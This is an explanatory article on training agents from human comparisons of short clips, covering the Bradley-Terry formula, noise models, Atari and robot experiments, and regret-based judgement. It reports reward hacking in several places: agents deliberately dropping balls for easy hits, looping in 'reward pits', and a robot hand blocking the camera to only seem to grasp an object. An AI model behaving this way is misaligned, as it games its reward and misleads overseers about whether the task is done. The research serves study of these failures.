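# The limits of human judgement of AI agents from short clips

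## How comparisons of short clips train an agent

An AI agent is a program that acts step by step in a game, simulator, robot or computer. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current picture on a screen, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one full attempt at a task. Engineers often improve a policy by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a formula gives each step a number called a reward, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward.

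That works well when somebody can write the formula, as with the many games that come with a score. But nobody quite knows how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg using a robot's sensors, and an agent trained on a slightly wrong formula can earn plenty of reward without doing the job. Most people can still recognise a clean table when they see one. So researchers record the agent, show people two short clips from the recording, and ask which is better. The people who judge the clips are called raters. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from the raters' choices to score behaviour, and that score replaces the missing formula.

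*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, or about four seconds per answer. The agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during that time, according to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by OpenAI, one of the two AI companies behind the work. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand. It multiplied the robot's backward roll by an expression containing height, joint activity and backward slide, with hand-picked weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The resulting flip was less elegant than the one trained from comparisons.

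OpenAI described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", which makes it the ideal case for this method. A clip shows the whole movement and everything important about it, and the raters were the researchers themselves, who knew exactly what they wanted. The method is less suited to tasks that are hard to judge as well as hard to specify.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

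1. The agent acts under its current policy, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of the resulting trajectories and sends them to a rater, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward model adjusts to fit the answers collected so far, and the agent goes on acting under the updated model.

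Contractors rated the clips for all but the backflip and a couple of other tasks. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs, taking three to five seconds on each. The researchers told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to count only events they saw in it. For ordinary Hopper training, better meant that the robot's centre moved to the right, with its height as the tiebreaker.

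When a person answers "left" or "right", the system records a full vote for that clip, and it records a tie as half a vote for each. It discards any pair marked "can't tell", so the reward model gets no data on which behaviour people couldn't judge. For the Atari games, the researchers also asked contractors to use "can't tell" as little as possible, and some of the recorded answers are presumably guesses.

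Raters' answers covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment, and the reward model extrapolated to the rest. To choose useful comparisons, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the data and showed raters the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it produced worse results than choosing pairs at random.

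The questions also have to keep coming while the agent learns. As the policy changes, the agent reaches situations that no early clip contained, and a reward model fitted only to early clips can be badly wrong about them. (One agent trained that way at the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score.)

### From answers to rewards

The reward model gives a number to each step. Raters never supply such numbers, so the method needs a rule that connects the numbers to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that resembles the rating system in chess. Add up the predicted rewards over the steps of each clip and call the sums R₁ and R₂. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first clip is then

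$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Suppose the sums are 3 and 2. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e² about 7.4, the chance is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training reverses this by starting from the raters' answers and searching for rewards that make those answers likely. The penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the rewards in the two clips sum to 3 and 2, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks the first clip and 1.31 when the rater picks the second, so answers the model rated as less likely change the rewards more. Raters don't mark which moment in a clip decided their choice, so the model has to learn this from many pairs, as certain kinds of step keep appearing in the winning clips.

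### What the 10% assumption covers

A tired contractor can hit the wrong arrow key as easily on an obvious pair of clips as on a close one. The plain formula is a poor fit for such slips because it implies that raters almost never make mistakes when one clip is much better. With a lead of 10, the predicted chance of a wrong choice is below 1 in 20,000.

Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. A random answer picks the first clip half the time, so in the worked example the prediction becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. The change matters more at the extremes, because predictions can no longer rise above 95% or fall below 5%. When a rater picks the wrong clip despite a lead of 10, the penalty drops from about 10 to about 3, so one mistaken keypress no longer distorts the whole model.

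This allowance is for random errors. Imagine 1,000 comparisons between a good clip and a bad one. If 10% of the answers are coin tosses, people still choose the good clip about 950 times, and collecting more answers makes the order more certain. Now imagine that the camera angle makes the bad clip look better, and people choose the bad clip 950 times. The same formula fits those answers equally well and gives the bad behaviour the higher reward. More answers from the same angle make this wrong order more certain. Hiring more people may not help either, because mistakes can be correlated across raters, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of training on human judgements.

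Some experimental evidence supports the distinction between random and patterned errors. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) took correct labels for three simulated walking and running tasks and flipped a share of them, either at random or according to a property of the clips, such as how similar the two were. They then trained agents with an algorithm designed to filter out wrong labels. At a 10% error rate, agents performed worse with patterned errors than with random ones in 83% of comparisons between the two.

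But patterned errors aren't always worse than random ones. Li and colleagues also had a small vision-language model, which reads images and text, label pairs of images for a pole-balancing task. It got about 46% of the pairs wrong and the agent still learned, while the same rate of random errors ruined training. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm. The harm seems to depend on whether the errors line up with a difference that matters to the task. These findings all come from programmed errors and a model's errors, and the researchers didn't measure how often people make each kind of error.

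### Simulated raters

To measure how much human raters harm an agent's training, experimenters need to compare it with the same training run without them. They replace the person with a simulated rater, a program that picks whichever clip earned the higher true score on the task. The experimenters know this score, but the agent does not see it.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the 2017 work, explains how comparing human and simulated raters helps show why an agent does badly. If an agent trained with a simulated rater does badly, either the reward model failed to fit the labels or the agent failed to maximise the learned reward. With human raters, the cause may also be that people mislabel clips or want something other than the true score. If the training method and the number of labels stay the same,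 the difference in results between human and simulated raters reflects those last two causes alone. To separate them, Ibarz and colleagues also ran simulated raters that gave wrong labels at a set rate.

The gap is therefore only partly error. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true score displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the lower-scoring clip because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. In the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, labels from people were usually somewhat less effective than simulated ones, but they were clearly more effective on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. This was apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

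On simple, visible tasks, training with human raters and training with simulated ones often give similar results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one method with both kinds of rater on seven sets of robot data, and reports average scores of 78.6 with simulated raters and 75.5 with people. The whole difference comes from two sets of data from a walking robot. On the other five, scores were very slightly higher with people.

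*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, calls perfect simulated raters unrealistic and includes flawed ones. One flips 10% of its answers, which is harsher than the 2017 assumption of occasional random answers, because half of random answers are correct. Others declare ties, skip pairs in which neither clip is any good, or weight the end of the clip so heavily that an event 20 steps earlier counts for about an eighth as much. The two training algorithms tested coped fairly well with correct labels and often did poorly with wrong ones. All of these raters still use the true rewards for the whole clip, so none misses an event because something blocked the view. A good result with simulated raters is therefore weak evidence about tasks where that can happen.

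### Current uses

Researchers still train agents by having people compare recordings of behaviour, mostly in robotics and with longer recordings. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device model to a humanoid robot that packs boxes, inserts bottles into a carrier and passes plates from hand to hand. People compared only 100 pairs of recorded attempts. A vision-language model proposed several step-by-step scorings of each attempt, and the researchers kept the scorings whose totals best matched the human choices and trained a reward model on them. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded nearly every time. People do a much smaller share of the work than they did in 2017, so each judgement has more influence on the training.

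Developers use the same format for testing. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,749 comparisons from crowdworkers who watched paired videos of six robot policies without knowing which was which. It then ranked the policies with the Bradley-Terry formula. The raters also had to explain their answers in writing, which made the answers more accurate. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that operate a desktop computer, in which a judge watches replays of two runs and picks one, declares a tie, rejects both or abstains. It has no measured results so far.

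### Three ways a judgement can fail

Sometimes the rater cannot see what matters. The standard scoring for the simulated robots of 2017 penalised large forces at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because forces don't show up in a video. They could do so because they knew about the problem in advance. In another early experiment nobody had anticipated it, and a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Replacing the human rater with a machine does not solve the problem. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 114 methods that use large pretrained models to score robots and tested 27 evaluators. None of the evaluators signalled when the decisive camera view was missing, whereas a human rater can press "can't tell".

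In other cases the recording contains everything the rater needs, but the rater cannot interpret it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment on written summaries in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They class this as a fundamental limit of the method, which better procedures can ease but not remove, and expect it to get worse as systems become more capable than the people who judge them.

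A rater may also be able to work out the answer but lack the time to check it. A rater who spends four seconds on each pair and is paid by the pair has a strong incentive to go with a first impression. Casper and colleagues consider lack of time a tractable problem, along with missing information.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Raters who can't see what happened need another camera or a fuller log, raters who find the recording confusing need expertise or tools, and raters who are rushed need more time for each pair. In practice it can be hard to tell which problem a study has, since a rater with no time to read a log learns about as little as a rater without one.

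## Atari games judged in clips of under two seconds

In the Atari experiments of 2017 and 2018, raters judged clips that lasted under two seconds and showed very little. The agents were small networks that learned each game from scratch. The work is old, but it is still useful evidence because the games are scored, so the researchers could compare the points earned by agents trained by people with those earned by agents trained by simulated raters.

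Christiano and colleagues used seven games. Pong is a simple table tennis game, and in Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of blocks. Enduro is a car race. BeamRider, Space Invaders and Seaquest are shooting games, and Seaquest is set underwater. In Q*bert the player avoids enemies while hopping around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours.

### What the raters had to go on

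For each question, contractors saw two clips of 25 steps each, or about 1.7 seconds, and answered within a few seconds. The researchers covered the score with a black patch, mainly because the reward model could otherwise have learned to rely on the displayed score instead of learning which events in the game were good. They also hid the number of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

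Contractors had written instructions to play the game for five minutes before rating any clips. The stated reason was that short clips often don't show what a game is about, especially to someone who has never played it. Someone who doesn't know that Q*bert is about changing colours could easily prefer the clip with more jumping. The instructions for the simulated robots didn't include this step, presumably because a goal like "move to the right" can be understood without practice.

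The rule to count only events seen in the clip meant ignoring whether one agent had more lives left or had reached a later level. The reward model adds up rewards only within the clip, so if a rater gives an agent credit for something it did a minute earlier, the model attaches that credit to whatever the agent happens to be doing now. (People may still weigh what seems about to happen when a clip stops early.)

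A clip that starts after the agent has died counts as average play, since the mistake came earlier. A clip that shows the death, or might contain a frame of it, is "definitely bad". Without this rule, two contractors could easily have given opposite ratings to the same motionless screen.

Raters also got a line or two on good and bad play in each game, to stop them from applying their own ideas of it. In Q*bert, for example, changing the colour of blocks is good, and jumping off the side or running into an enemy is very bad. Some of these guides left a lot to raters' judgement. The one for Breakout listed hitting the ball, breaking blocks and not losing the ball as things to look for, but included no rule for choosing between a clip with more hits and one with more broken blocks.

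### Results from 5,500 answers

Each agent trained for 50 million steps on 5,500 human answers. Giving those answers took roughly five hours, which the researchers priced at about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

On most games, human answers worked as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers (3,300). Christiano and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this gap besides human error. Different contractors worked on the same training run and may have judged by different standards. They also worked at uneven rates, so a burst of answers could all concern the agent's behaviour at one point in training, leaving its later behaviour almost unrated. Better scheduling could fix that even if people judged no better. Each human result also comes from a single run, while the simulated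 results are averages of three.

Human feedback worked worst on Q*bert, where the agent never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to evaluate. With a simulated rater judging clips of the same length, the agent eventually did almost as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. So 1.7 seconds of Q*bert contains enough information for a program that can look up the points. People probably couldn't make out enough in that time, but there was only one human run, so the result may also have been bad luck.

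In Enduro, an agent trained on human judgements did better than one trained on the true score with the same algorithm, and about as well as one trained with DQN, another standard algorithm. An agent that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely earns the points it is supposed to learn from. A simulated rater has the same problem, because it declares a tie whenever neither clip contains any points. The human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from long before it first overtook one.

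Researchers call this reward shaping, which means rewarding steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself. The Enduro raters helped by departing from the true score, but a year later, raters in other games departed from it in a similar way and did a lot of damage.

### Separating the causes of a low score

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the player has to explore for a long time between rewards. They started the agents off with a few recorded games by an expert player. The raters were again contractors with no background in reinforcement learning, and were again told to judge only what the clip showed. They answered up to 6,800 questions per game at about 750 an hour, or just under five seconds each.

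Human answers gave better results than simulated ones only in BeamRider. In most games the two did about equally well, but human answers did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues then examined whether the cause was a poor reward model, a poor agent, mislabelled clips, or raters who wanted something other than the score.

The researchers checked the reward model by adding up its predicted rewards over stretches of play and plotting the totals against the game score. If a model has learned the score, the plot is a straight line. The models trained on simulated answers came reasonably close to this in most games, so poor fit couldn't explain much in those games.

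Seaquest exposed a weakness that even a perfect rater can't remove. In that game the player collects divers and brings them to the surface, which pays far more than shooting fish. But a comparison records only which clip is better. A clip worth 10 points against one worth 11 produces the same answer as 10 against 100, and the model can learn the difference only from other pairs that happen to link the two. The Seaquest agents never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues blame this partly on the missing sizes and partly on their own set-up, in which the small penalty for ending a game cost less than the extra shooting time was worth. With the expert recordings and simulated answers, the agent scored about 500, against 12,400 for one trained on the true score. (That second agent received points at every step, so it had far more information to learn from.)

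### Mislabelled clips

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that the raters got between 5% and 10% of answers wrong. When simulated raters made mistakes at those rates, the effect was minor in most games, with the exception of Montezuma's Revenge.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple full of traps and rarely scores, so in most pairs neither clip contains any points. Ibarz and colleagues note that such games yield few informative answers, which is probably why mistakes do so much harm. As an invented example, if 95% of 6,800 pairs contain no points, only 340 pairs carry any information about scoring. A rater who errs on 5% of all pairs also gives 340 wrong answers, nearly all of them preferences between two clips without points. The reward model can't distinguish these answers from correct ones.

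More errors in human judgements do not always slow an agent's learning. *MENTOR* (2024), which trained agents on tasks such as pushing an object with a robot arm, found that people's answers differed from simulated ones 10% to 20% of the time, yet agents learned at comparable rates with either. Some of the differences may have reflected what people wanted rather than mistakes.

In Pong and Breakout, random mistakes at the observed rate had little effect, yet the agents trained by people did clearly worse. Most of the loss must have come from something more systematic.

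### What the raters rewarded instead

In both games, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agents learned this preference and sometimes let the ball drop on purpose, because the game then restarts with a ball that is easy to hit. If the reward model gives 1 for a hit and subtracts 0.5 for a lost ball, an agent that lets a hard-to-reach ball go and then makes the easy hit gains 0.5 overall. Under Pong's own scoring, it would lose a point and gain nothing.

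The contractors probably arrived at this because a good hit fits easily into 1.7 seconds, while the point it leads to may come after the clip ends. If they followed the rule to judge only what they saw, they would naturally reward the hit. The Pong guide did include an instruction to value getting the ball past the opponent, but many clips would not have shown that.

In Pong, the agent trained on human labels improved significantly as the number of labels went up, so a bias that raters share need not outweigh everything else they convey. The Breakout result is less certain, because there was only one run with the full set of human labels and scores varied a lot between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered that it could tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. But the plots of predicted reward against points show the same mismatch in Breakout as in Pong,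 and they don't depend on the agent finding that trick.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. This was a reasonable response, since the game is set in a temple full of traps where standing still is safe. The raters may simply have been following the 2017 instructions, which described any visible death as "definitely bad". That rule had settled an ambiguity between raters, but in this game it also made their judgements conflict with the score.

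The raters also tried to help, and their answers show that they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, much as the Enduro raters had favoured progress towards passing a car. In the games that depend on exploration, this preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. For example, if raters like to see the agent walking towards a door, the reward model learns to reward steps towards the door. Because going through the door would end that reward, the agent can keep collecting it indefinitely by walking up to the door, backing away and walking up again.

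Encouragement may have worked in Enduro because the road runs in one direction, so an agent that keeps closing in on other cars will eventually overtake them. In a temple with rooms and ladders, it can go back and forth forever. This is hard for a rater to notice in a clip of under two seconds, because the tenth approach to the door looks exactly like the first. Ibarz and colleagues found that the expert recordings guided exploration more consistently than the raters' encouragement.

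### One clip against one minute

Some of the raters' errors mattered less over longer stretches of play. Ibarz and colleagues compared predicted reward with points in Q*bert over 25 steps, the length of a clip, and over 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute. Over 25 steps, the reward model trained on human answers missed fine distinctions that the one trained on simulated answers captured, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, both models' predictions lined up well with the score. The pattern was similar in Hero.

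Small errors in different directions tend to cancel. A stretch of 1,000 steps contains 40 stretches of 25. If the model is off by about one point in each, too high as often as too low, the errors add up to only about six points (the square root of 40) over the whole minute. If it is one point too high every time, they add up to 40. Missing the second tile is apparently an error that cancels, because good play covers plenty of tiles and the agent ends up with roughly the right credit. Preferring hits to points is an error in a consistent direction, so a longer stretch doesn't help. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the models trained on people's judgements failed to match the score.

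The Q*bert result also casts some doubt on the 2017 explanation that clips of this game were too confusing to judge. If they were, people's answers should not have produced a reward model that tracks the score over a minute of play. But the 2018 agent had the advantages of starting from expert recordings, which helped greatly in this game, and using a different learning algorithm. The clips may have been too confusing to train an agent from scratch but still clear enough to improve one that already knew how to play.

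### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues used the plots to check each reward model on the behaviour of the agent that had trained alongside it. To test whether a finished model could be used to train a new agent, they took the model from the most successful run of each game, froze it so that no further answers could change it, and trained an agent on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although having a fully trained reward model from the start should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The training curves show the predicted reward and the true score rising together until the agent finds a loophole, after which the predicted reward keeps climbing while the true score collapses. Researchers call this reward hacking. Ibarz and colleagues connect it to the reward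 model's coarse fit over short stretches, which an agent can exploit when rewards are slightly mistimed. For example, if the model gives the reward just before the agent picks up a key, the agent may get the most predicted reward by hovering next to the key and never taking it.

Because of this result, Ibarz and colleagues recommend against freezing the reward model. If raters keep answering during training, they see clips of the exploit as soon as the agent uses it regularly. They mark those clips down, and the updated model stops rewarding the exploit. In the experiments with continuing feedback, the score dropped for a time while predicted reward rose, particularly when the answers contained many errors. But the agents recovered, and reward hacking persisted only with frozen models.

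In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found similar failures with frozen reward models outside Atari, in small grid-like problems and simulated robots. The severity of the failures could depend on the reward model's design and on which trajectories were in its training data. They argue that researchers should routinely test a learned reward by training new agents on it, because an agent trained alongside the reward can do well even when the reward doesn't capture the intended behaviour.

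*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also supports this remedy. Its method starts with a flawed reward formula, lets an agent exploit it, and collects comparisons between that agent and a safer reference policy. It then uses the comparisons to lower the reward for the offending steps, and repeats the process. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method matched or beat every alternative tested. But the raters were simulated and judged whole trajectories, so no part of an exploit was left out of the comparisons.

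The reply of Ibarz and colleagues has the same weakness, because continuing feedback closes a loophole only if the raters recognise it as one. A simulated rater always detects missing points. The frozen models probably came from simulated raters too, because only those experiments had several runs per game to choose the best from. The people who rated Pong and Breakout kept answering throughout training, but this did not stop the agents from dropping balls, because the reward for easy hits came from the raters' own preferences.

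### Later tests with real raters

Few researchers have since run experiments like these with people. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed 45 studies of learning from comparisons published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their method with anyone besides the authors, and only 41% of those that did included non-experts.

In a recent test on Atari games, *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 human raters with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons per game in Pong, Breakout, Q*bert, Seaquest and Asterix. In Q*bert, their own method scored about 13,500, and the four methods they compared it with scored between 6,800 and 8,300. The 2018 agents trained without expert recordings scored between 5,800 and 7,800 after training on several thousand simulated answers. People can evidently give useful judgements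 of Q*bert. However, the agents in the new test learned from a fixed collection of recordings, so they didn't have to discover good play for themselves. Yang and colleagues also didn't run simulated raters for comparison.

Crowdsourcing can also work on a larger scale. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from crowdworkers for 30 tasks and filtered them twice to remove unreliable ones. The resulting agents were competitive with agents trained on carefully designed reward formulas. Such filtering should catch careless raters, but it is less likely to catch an opinion that most raters share.

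Other studies have compared people with simulated raters on virtual robots. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate single clips instead of comparing pairs. Participants chose scales with 4 to 12 grades and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores. Even so, agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. Success is easy to see in both of the tasks used, moving an arm to a target and making the one-legged Hopper hop.

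In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority decided. After the first round of questions, when the figure was still flailing, agents trained on human answers did better on all three tasks than agents trained on simulated answers about the same clips. As in Enduro, people could identify behaviour worth encouraging before the agent performed well.

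Feedback ended after 190,000 steps, and training continued to 500,000 steps using the reward models learned by then. The scores below are fractions of the score achieved by an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | People, during feedback | Simulated, during feedback | People, after feedback ended | Simulated, after feedback ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
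| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

While the questions continued, it made almost no difference who answered them. After they stopped, the agents trained by people fell behind, most of all at standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give worse guidance as behaviour approaches the target, because both clips then look nearly right, and that the reward models learned from their answers carry over less well to good behaviour.

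Each pair received 50 votes, so random errors should mostly have cancelled out. Using only the pairs on which people agreed strongly made no meaningful difference. The raters seem to have missed the same things. In Metcalf and colleagues' example of walking learned from human answers, the figure has both feet off the ground at once, so it is running rather than walking.

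## A delivery task judged before its outcome is known

Most short clips end before they show the result of the agent's actions. A few seconds of a delivery run, for example, usually end with the van still on the road. The rater can judge either what happened in the clip or what outcome seemed likely when it stopped, and these can lead to opposite answers.

The Atari contractors had instructions to judge only what they saw, but people seem to look ahead anyway. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the reward functions learned in the 2017 experiments reflected future rewards, which suggests that the raters had taken those rewards into account.

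Sometimes the rule gives a rater no basis for choosing between two clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a task in which the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so they tie under the rule, but almost anyone would pick the one in which the agent gets closer. Clips also tie in games like chess and football, where nearly every clip earns nothing because all the reward comes at the end.

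### Partial return and regret

The sum of the rewards inside a clip is its partial return. For a clip of n steps with rewards r₁ to rₙ, it is

$$\text{partial return} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge clips by regret instead. This requires a number for how promising a situation is. The value V of a situation is the total reward the agent would collect from there on if it made the best possible choice every time. In a task without chance,

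$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

V(start) is the most the agent could have earned from the start of the clip onward. The bracket contains what it earned during the clip plus the most it can still earn afterwards. The difference, called regret, is how much the agent lost through its actions in the clip. Regret is 0 for perfect play and increases with every mistake.

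Suppose the goal in the step-counting task is five steps away, so V(start) is −5. If the agent takes two steps towards the goal, it has earned −2 and can earn −3 over the remaining three steps, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps in the wrong direction, it has also earned −2 but now needs seven more steps, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

To predict a choice, Knox and colleagues use the same Bradley-Terry formula as before, with minus the regret in place of the sum of rewards. Their example of two cars near a brick wall shows how much difference this can make. In one clip, a car drives fast towards the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash gets away with a scrape. Here is the example with some illustrative numbers:

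| | Car heading for the wall | Car that escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Value at the end | −5 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 5) = 5 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

The escaping car starts at −1 because a scrape was the best result it could still achieve. Its partial return is 1 lower than the other car's, so the partial-return formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers the car heading for the wall. Its regret is 5 lower, so the regret formula gives a chance of over 99% that the rater prefers the escaping car. A contractor who followed the Atari instructions exactly would have to choose the car about to crash, because nothing bad has happened to it yet.

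When luck is involved, Knox and colleagues adjust the definition of regret so that it measures only the quality of the decision. For example, suppose an agent can either take a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, or choose a safe option that leaves it with 0. Raters who always pick the better outcome will rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10, so an agent can't learn whether to gamble from these rankings, however many it gets. Raters who judge the decision would prefer the safe option when the prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11, even in a clip where the gamble loses.

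### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues compared the two formulas using people's judgements of a simple delivery game. A van moves one square at a time around a ten-by-ten grid. The game ends when the van reaches the destination, which adds 50 to the score, or hits a sheep, which subtracts 50. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin on the square adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1 more. The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot and the best route to be hard to work out, because they thought many real tasks are like this.

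The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The researchers explained the rewards as dollars gained and lost, and had each person drive the van on practice maps that taught one or two rules at a time. Each person also played the real map twice. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell" for each pair.

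The researchers recruited 143 people and kept the answers of 50. They dropped 58 people who did poorly in a quiz about the rules, and another 35 who at some point preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The final 1,812 answers come from people who understood the game and paid attention. About two thirds of the recruits didn't qualify, even after this much training, so studies that check less may include many answers from people who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention.

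Nearly 30 million pairs of three-move clips were possible. The researchers sampled pairs with a range of differences in reward and in value, and intentionally included many on which the two formulas disagree. They later added pairs in which one clip reaches the end of the game.

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. The average penalty per answer, calculated as in the training method (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice), was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.69. The formulas typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 56% and 54% respectively. Regret's advantage is therefore small, and both formulas leave much unexplained. Adding a fixed chance of random answers, like the 10% in the 2017 method, improved neither formula.

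A more flexible formula, which fits a separate weight to each ingredient of regret, did better than both, with a penalty of 0.55. Relative to a weight of 1 for the reward inside the clip, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the value at the end and 0.53 for the value at the start. (Partial return would give both of these a weight of 0, and regret would give both a weight of 1.) So people cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the reward it collected on the way, but they only half allowed for where it had started. A van that starts next to its destination therefore probably gets some credit for its starting position.

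### What the van learned

Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the answers under each formula and found the best policy for those rewards. They scored the policies on a scale where random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. With all 1,812 answers, both formulas led to near-perfect driving. When they split the answers into sets of roughly 18 to 90, the regret formula produced near-perfect driving more often.

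Excluding the pairs added later left 1,437 answers, which gave a score of 0.999 with regret and −12.7 with partial return. The partial-return score is far worse than that of driving at random.

The cause is mostly arithmetic, so this result doesn't prove that people's answers make no sense as judgements of partial return. In the original pairs, both clips always contained the same number of ordinary moves. If the learned reward for every move goes up by 2, both sums rise equally and the predicted choices stay the same. So the answers can't be used to tell whether a move loses a point or gains one. But if moving gains a point, the best policy is to drive around forever and never deliver anything. The later pairs solved this by including clips in which the game ends early and no further reward follows. Regret doesn't have this problem, because rewarding every move would change which moves are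 mistakes.

Knox and colleagues also proved more generally that, with unlimited answers from raters who judge by regret, the learned rewards lead to exactly the right set of best policies. There is no such guarantee for raters who judge by partial return. But regret is harder to compute, because training depends on knowing the best possible play under each set of rewards considered. The researchers could approximate this because the game was tiny, and they left extending it to complex tasks for later research.

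### When training misreads the answers

Most training methods still assume that people judge by partial return. If people actually judge by regret, that assumption is wrong for every answer. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why many of these methods still work well.

If people's choices are based on regret, the number that the training method finds for each step is the negative of that step's regret. This number is called the advantage. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. The method then trains the agent as if these advantages were rewards.

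If the numbers are exact, this does no harm. The agent gets the highest total by always taking the action worth 0, which is also the best action under the true rewards. It also learns faster, because each number already reflects the long-term consequences. A chess agent trained this way would lose points as soon as it made a bad move, rather than when it lost the game.

The learned numbers are only approximate, and comparing equal-length clips can't show whether they are all too high or too low. Suppose a step towards the goal should get 0 and a step back should get −2. If the model learns 1.5 and −0.5, it predicts the same choices, but going back and forth earns 1 per round trip, so the agent can earn more by repeating this forever than by finishing. If the model learns −1.5 and −3.5, every step lowers the total, so the agent will end the task as soon as possible, even when it should keep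 going.

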